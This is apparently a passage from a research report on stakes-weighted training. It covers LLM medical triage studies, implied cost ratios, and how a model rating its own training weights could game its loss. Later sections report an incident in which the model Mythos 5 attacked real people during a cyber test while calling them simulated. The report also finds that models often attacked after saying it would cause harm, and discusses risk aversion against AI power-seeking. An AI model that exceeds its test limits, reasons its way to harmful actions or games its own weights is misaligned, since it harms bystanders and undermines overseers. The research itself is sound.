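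A designer could rely less on artificial messages by collecting a few real high-stakes conversations that experts have confirmed. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this approach on spam and dishonest answers. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, their best probes usually did better when trained on hundreds or thousands of negatives than on equal numbers of positives and negatives. On the spam task, doubling the positives with examples written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Using GPT-4o-mini to expand them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn its style. Spam is much easier to define than high stakes, though, and these test sets were also balanced, so precision on real traffic would again be lower than the scores suggest.

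## Language models that judge the stakes themselves

The previous section described a separate, much smaller classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels. A designer could also have a language model judge the stakes of the cases it handles, or of its own training examples. The most detailed measurements of such judgements come from medical triage, where physicians can decide which answers were right.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

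The first section mentioned a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only about 48% of clear emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 patient scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied each of the 60 texts in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex. Three physicians independently chose the right level of urgency for each case and agreed closely.

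The service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 emergency cases. But those cases are 16 variants each of only four texts, which describe either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The service missed 28 of the 32 asthma cases and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed none of 128. The 48% therefore mostly reflects one kind of asthma attack, and could be much higher or lower for another set of emergencies.

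In one asthma response, the service noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but then explained it away.

Details that should not matter also changed its judgement. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations shifted when the text included a remark from a friend or relative, such as that it was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% without one. In another scenario, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the text gave only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results.

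### The cost ratio behind a recommendation

Yamin and colleagues used the same patient cases to find out why a model that ranks patients well might still send too few of them to hospital. They gave each case to a model in two separate conversations, asking in one only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in the other only for a yes or no on whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

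Together, the two answers imply a cost ratio, because the threshold formula also works in reverse. If a model starts to recommend hospital once its own probability exceeds t, it acts as though a missed emergency is

r = (1 − t) / t

times as bad as a false alarm. A model that switches at 20% has an implied ratio of 4, and one that switches at 80% has an implied ratio of 1/4, so it treats a needless trip as the worse error. Real models do not switch at a single sharp point. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to each model's answers and took the probability at which yes and no were equally likely.

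They did this for 18 configurations: six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning. When the prompt gave no priorities, the implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety and changed with the amount of reasoning. ChatGPT Health was near the other extreme. It avoided needless referrals but missed emergencies as a result. Other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the remaining patients.

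An implied ratio depends on the model's own probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for most models. Suppose a model starts to recommend hospital when it estimates a 10% chance of an emergency. Its implied ratio is 9. If 20% of the patients given that estimate are really emergencies, the ratio in practice is 4. The method shows how a model's recommendations relate to its probability estimates, but measuring the trade-off patients really get would require correctly labelled cases.

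The AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 given in the first section were also measured on emergency cases that covered only two illnesses. Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the textbook emergencies added and the borderline cases counted as emergencies, for a total of 640 emergencies among 1,248 cases. The models' AUROCs at high reasoning dropped to between 0.88 and 0.94. Cases are harder to rank when physicians are unsure whether the patient needs a hospital that day.

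*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes the original result to an exam-like format. The prompts required a choice among four letters, told the service to rely only on the information given and did not allow clarifying questions. Rigidity alone is an unlikely explanation, because the second study's format was just as rigid and the other models still caught nearly all the emergencies. But a yes-or-no question also removes the option of seeing a doctor within 48 hours, which ChatGPT Health had chosen in every emergency it missed.

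Newer models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Following a stated ratio

Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt how bad a missed emergency was compared with a needless referral. They used seven ratios, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and recovered the implied ratio each time.

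The OpenAI and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of this range when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted, and kept favouring safety even when told to avoid needless referrals. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results.

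A hospital can also leave the ratio out of the prompt, ask the model only for probabilities, and find the best cut-off using a modest number of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. It has to find the cut-off again if the relationship between the model's probabilities and real outcomes changes.

### If such a model labelled training data

These experiments tested decisions, and nobody trained a model on the answers. But a designer could easily use a model's recommendations as stakes labels, giving a weight of 10 to every case the model would send to hospital and 1 to the rest. The next table gives the average weights. As an illustration, its last two rows pair the lower and the upper ends of the ranges above.

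| Label source | Emergencies flagged | Other cases flagged | Average weight, emergencies | Average weight, other cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | 10% | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| A model at the lower ends | 94% | 12% | 9.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| A model at the upper ends | 100% | 28% | 10.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

So a model that flags every emergency may be no better as a source of weights than one that misses half of them. Its false alarms may be sensible when the aim is to protect patients, but using them as labels dilutes the weights, as lowering the probe's cut-off did.

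The two sources with a ratio of 2.8 would still harm training in different ways. ChatGPT Health flagged 27 of 32 ketoacidosis cases and 4 of 32 asthma cases, so ketoacidosis would get an average weight of about 8.6 and severe asthma about 2.1, almost the same as the 1.9 for patients with no emergency. Training with these labels would therefore put almost no extra emphasis on the asthma attacks.

Using recommendations as labels also counts the cost ratio twice. A model with an implied ratio of 10 flags any case with a probability above 9%. If the designer then multiplies flagged cases by 10, a case with a 10% chance of being an emergency gets the full weight of 10, when its average weight should be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. It's better to ask the model for the probability p and set the weight to 1 + 9p, after checking the probabilities against reviewed cases.

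Cost makes the problem worse, because labelling millions of examples is cheaper with a small model and little reasoning, the kind of setup that responded least to instructions about the cost ratio. A small model can also miss how urgent a case is. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, which comes from a company that runs its own triage software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B told all 100 emergency patients to go to hospital at once, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B told only 23 to do so and the other 77 to go later the same day.

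In the same test, a program could score well on decisions without producing useful stakes labels. Under the test's penalty table for clinics where missed emergencies matter most, a dummy program that sends everyone to hospital immediately had the lowest penalty (0.70 per patient, against 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6), helped by the fact that half of the test patients were emergencies. It would be worthless as a source of stakes labels, because giving everyone equal weight is the same as using no weights.

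### When a rating multiplies the model's own loss

So far the labeller and the model in training have been separate. Suppose instead that the model in training rates the stakes of its own training examples. It answers the painkiller question from the first section badly, with a loss of 2, and its own rating gives the question a weight of 5. The example adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the total loss. If the model had rated the question as minor, with a weight of 1, the same bad answer would have added only 2 × 1 = 2.

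Training can push the model's stakes ratings down without any intent on the model's part. The weighted loss on one example is wℓ, where w is the weight set by the rating and ℓ is the unweighted loss. Its slope with respect to w is ℓ, which is positive whenever the answer is imperfect. Every training step that adjusts the rating therefore lowers it, and lowers it fastest on the examples where the model does worst. Eventually every example has the lowest weight the scale allows, and training again treats all errors alike.

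Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the formula in the first section does, prevents this collapse but produces something worse. The slope for example i becomes

(ℓᵢ − L) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where L is the weighted average loss. Training now lowers the weight of examples with an above-average loss and raises the weight of those with a below-average loss. The table shows the result for the painkiller question, with a loss of 2, and the dinner recipe, with a loss of 0.5.

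| Ratings | Weight, painkillers | Weight, recipe | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1 | 1.86 |
| Both minor | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Reversed | 1 | 10 | 0.64 |

The lowest loss comes from rating the recipe as serious and the overdose as trivial.

Engineers can keep training from directly lowering the weight by treating it as a fixed number when they calculate how to adjust the model. That is not enough in reinforcement learning if the model writes a stakes rating before its answer and the penalty for a wrong answer is proportional to that rating. Among wrong answers to the same question, those with lower ratings then lose fewer points, so training makes low ratings more common. An ambulance service benefits similarly by reclassifying late calls as less urgent, although someone has to decide to do that.

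All of this follows from the arithmetic, but none of the systems described so far shows a model's stakes ratings collapsing this way, because their weights came from designers, rules, people or other models.

### Remedies for self-rated weights

The simplest remedy is to use a frozen labeller, either a separate model or a copy of the model from before training, that rates every example once. Nothing the model learns can then change the weights on its training examples. The labeller should also be given only the user's question. If it is given the model's answer as well, the model can still learn to write answers that look less serious, which is the problem with severity graders described earlier.

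Freezing the labeller stops the gaming but keeps the labeller's mistakes, and a frozen copy of the model being trained is likely to make the same mistakes as that model. If a model doesn't recognise that an asthma attack is dangerous, it will give bad advice and also rate the question as minor. Training would then give no extra weight to a dangerous mistake. Using a different model as the labeller helps to the extent that its errors differ, but the correlations between model judges in the previous section suggest that they often don't.

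Another remedy is to charge the model for low ratings. In 2018, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla used such a charge to let a vision network learn how much weight to give each of its tasks. In a simplified form, training minimises

wℓ − c ln w

for some constant c. The second term grows without limit as w approaches zero, so the weight can't collapse. Setting the slope to zero gives

w = c / ℓ

With c = 5, the recipe gets a weight of 10 and the painkiller question a weight of 2.5. The penalty keeps the weights above zero, but they still depend only on the loss, so the painkiller question gets less weight despite its higher stakes. Giving high-loss tasks less weight made sense for the original purpose, because a task with a noisy target has a high loss however well the network learns it, and should count for less.

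A charge for departing from an outside label works better. If a physician's label implies a weight of w\*, the designer can add k(w − w\*)² to the loss, and the best rating for the model becomes

w = w\* − ℓ / (2k)

For w\* = 10 and a loss of 2, the model's rating settles at 9 if k is 1 and at 5 if k is 0.2. The model still underrates the stakes of questions it gets wrong, though only slightly when the penalty is strong. But a designer who has physicians' labels for every example can use them directly. If only some examples have labels, it is cleaner to train the rating on those alone, freeze it, and apply it to the rest, which makes the label source an ordinary classifier.

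People can also spot-check the model's ratings. Underrating the painkiller question saves the model 8 points. If people check 1% of the ratings, the penalty for a rating that is too low has to exceed 800 points for honest ratings to score better on average. If they check 20%, it has to exceed 40 points. Very large penalties can also make training unstable, as they did in the work on confidence targets.

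### A model that knew the harm and continued

An accurate stakes rating is of limited use if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. The clearest evidence of this comes from a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks when Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model's reasoning described them as simulated characters. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

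*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the institute later replayed the situation. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target.

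Mythos 5's answers changed with the evidence. After about four insertions on average, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the limits of the test. But its actions did not change, and even with all 16 insertions it still attacked in every run.

Information about the harm had no measurable effect on the model's behaviour, but when the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They still found this worrying. The triage models also had explicit instructions about costs when they changed their decisions.

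Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

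Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. The other runs contained no such reasoning, so a system that relies on the model to recognize a serious situation would have had no judgment of the stakes to use.

When Mythos 5 did justify itself, its errors all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the target, all favouring this conclusion, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model they tested. This may be partly because the target in the original incident was real, which makes a poor argument that it was real harder to recognise as poor. But careless mistakes would normally be less one-sided, and the researchers take the pattern as support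 for what they call motivated reasoning. A model that rates the stakes in the middle of a task could similarly skew its rating towards whatever lets the task continue.

The replay's target was simulated, so a model that recognised this could attack it without endangering anyone. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it recognised simulations too often. They also ran the models without the usual filters against cyberattacks. The original incident is harder to dismiss because it involved real people.

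The results favour labelling stakes by asking about them in a conversation separate from the task, because Mythos 5 was mostly right when asked directly and given enough evidence. The replay didn't test whether training with weights based on those answers would change what a model does in a long task. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training.

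### Caution learned from small gambles

Training data can't include the highest-stakes situations, because nobody can safely let a model make real mistakes in them. Behaviour learned in lower-stakes situations has to carry over to them.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion carries over to situations unlike those in training. *Risk aversion* is a preference for a smaller but likelier gain over a larger but less likely one. A risk-averse person might take a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100, although the toss is worth $50 on average. The idea is that a risk-averse AI system with bad goals would rather cooperate with people for a modest reward than gamble on seizing power.

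Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was trained to choose cautiously between gambles with prizes of up to $100. It was then given gambles with far larger prizes, in which one option stood for cooperating and another for rebelling. Across both sets of gambles, the largest prize is 10^98 times the smallest.

| Method | Share choosing the safe option at enormous stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
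| Activation steering (changing the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | about 70% |

Another method, which the researchers call tie training, also reached about 70%. They found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. Caution carries over to a surprising extent, given that nothing in training came near those amounts.

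The model still takes the dangerous option in 30% of cases. If it faced ten such choices independently, it would have only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of choosing safely every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

They also trained a reward model to score reasoning about such gambles, and in 99.6% of comparisons it scored suitably cautious reasoning above reasoning that was too bold or too timid. Picking the better of two texts is easier than producing the right choice, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But as with Mythos 5, it was much easier to get a model to judge choices correctly than to make the right ones.

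Unlike stakes weighting, the experiment didn't give any example extra weight, and its stakes were the size of the model's own possible winnings rather than the harm an error would do to someone else. The gambles were also word problems that stated the odds and prizes, whereas in the security incident the model first had to recognise that anything was at stake.
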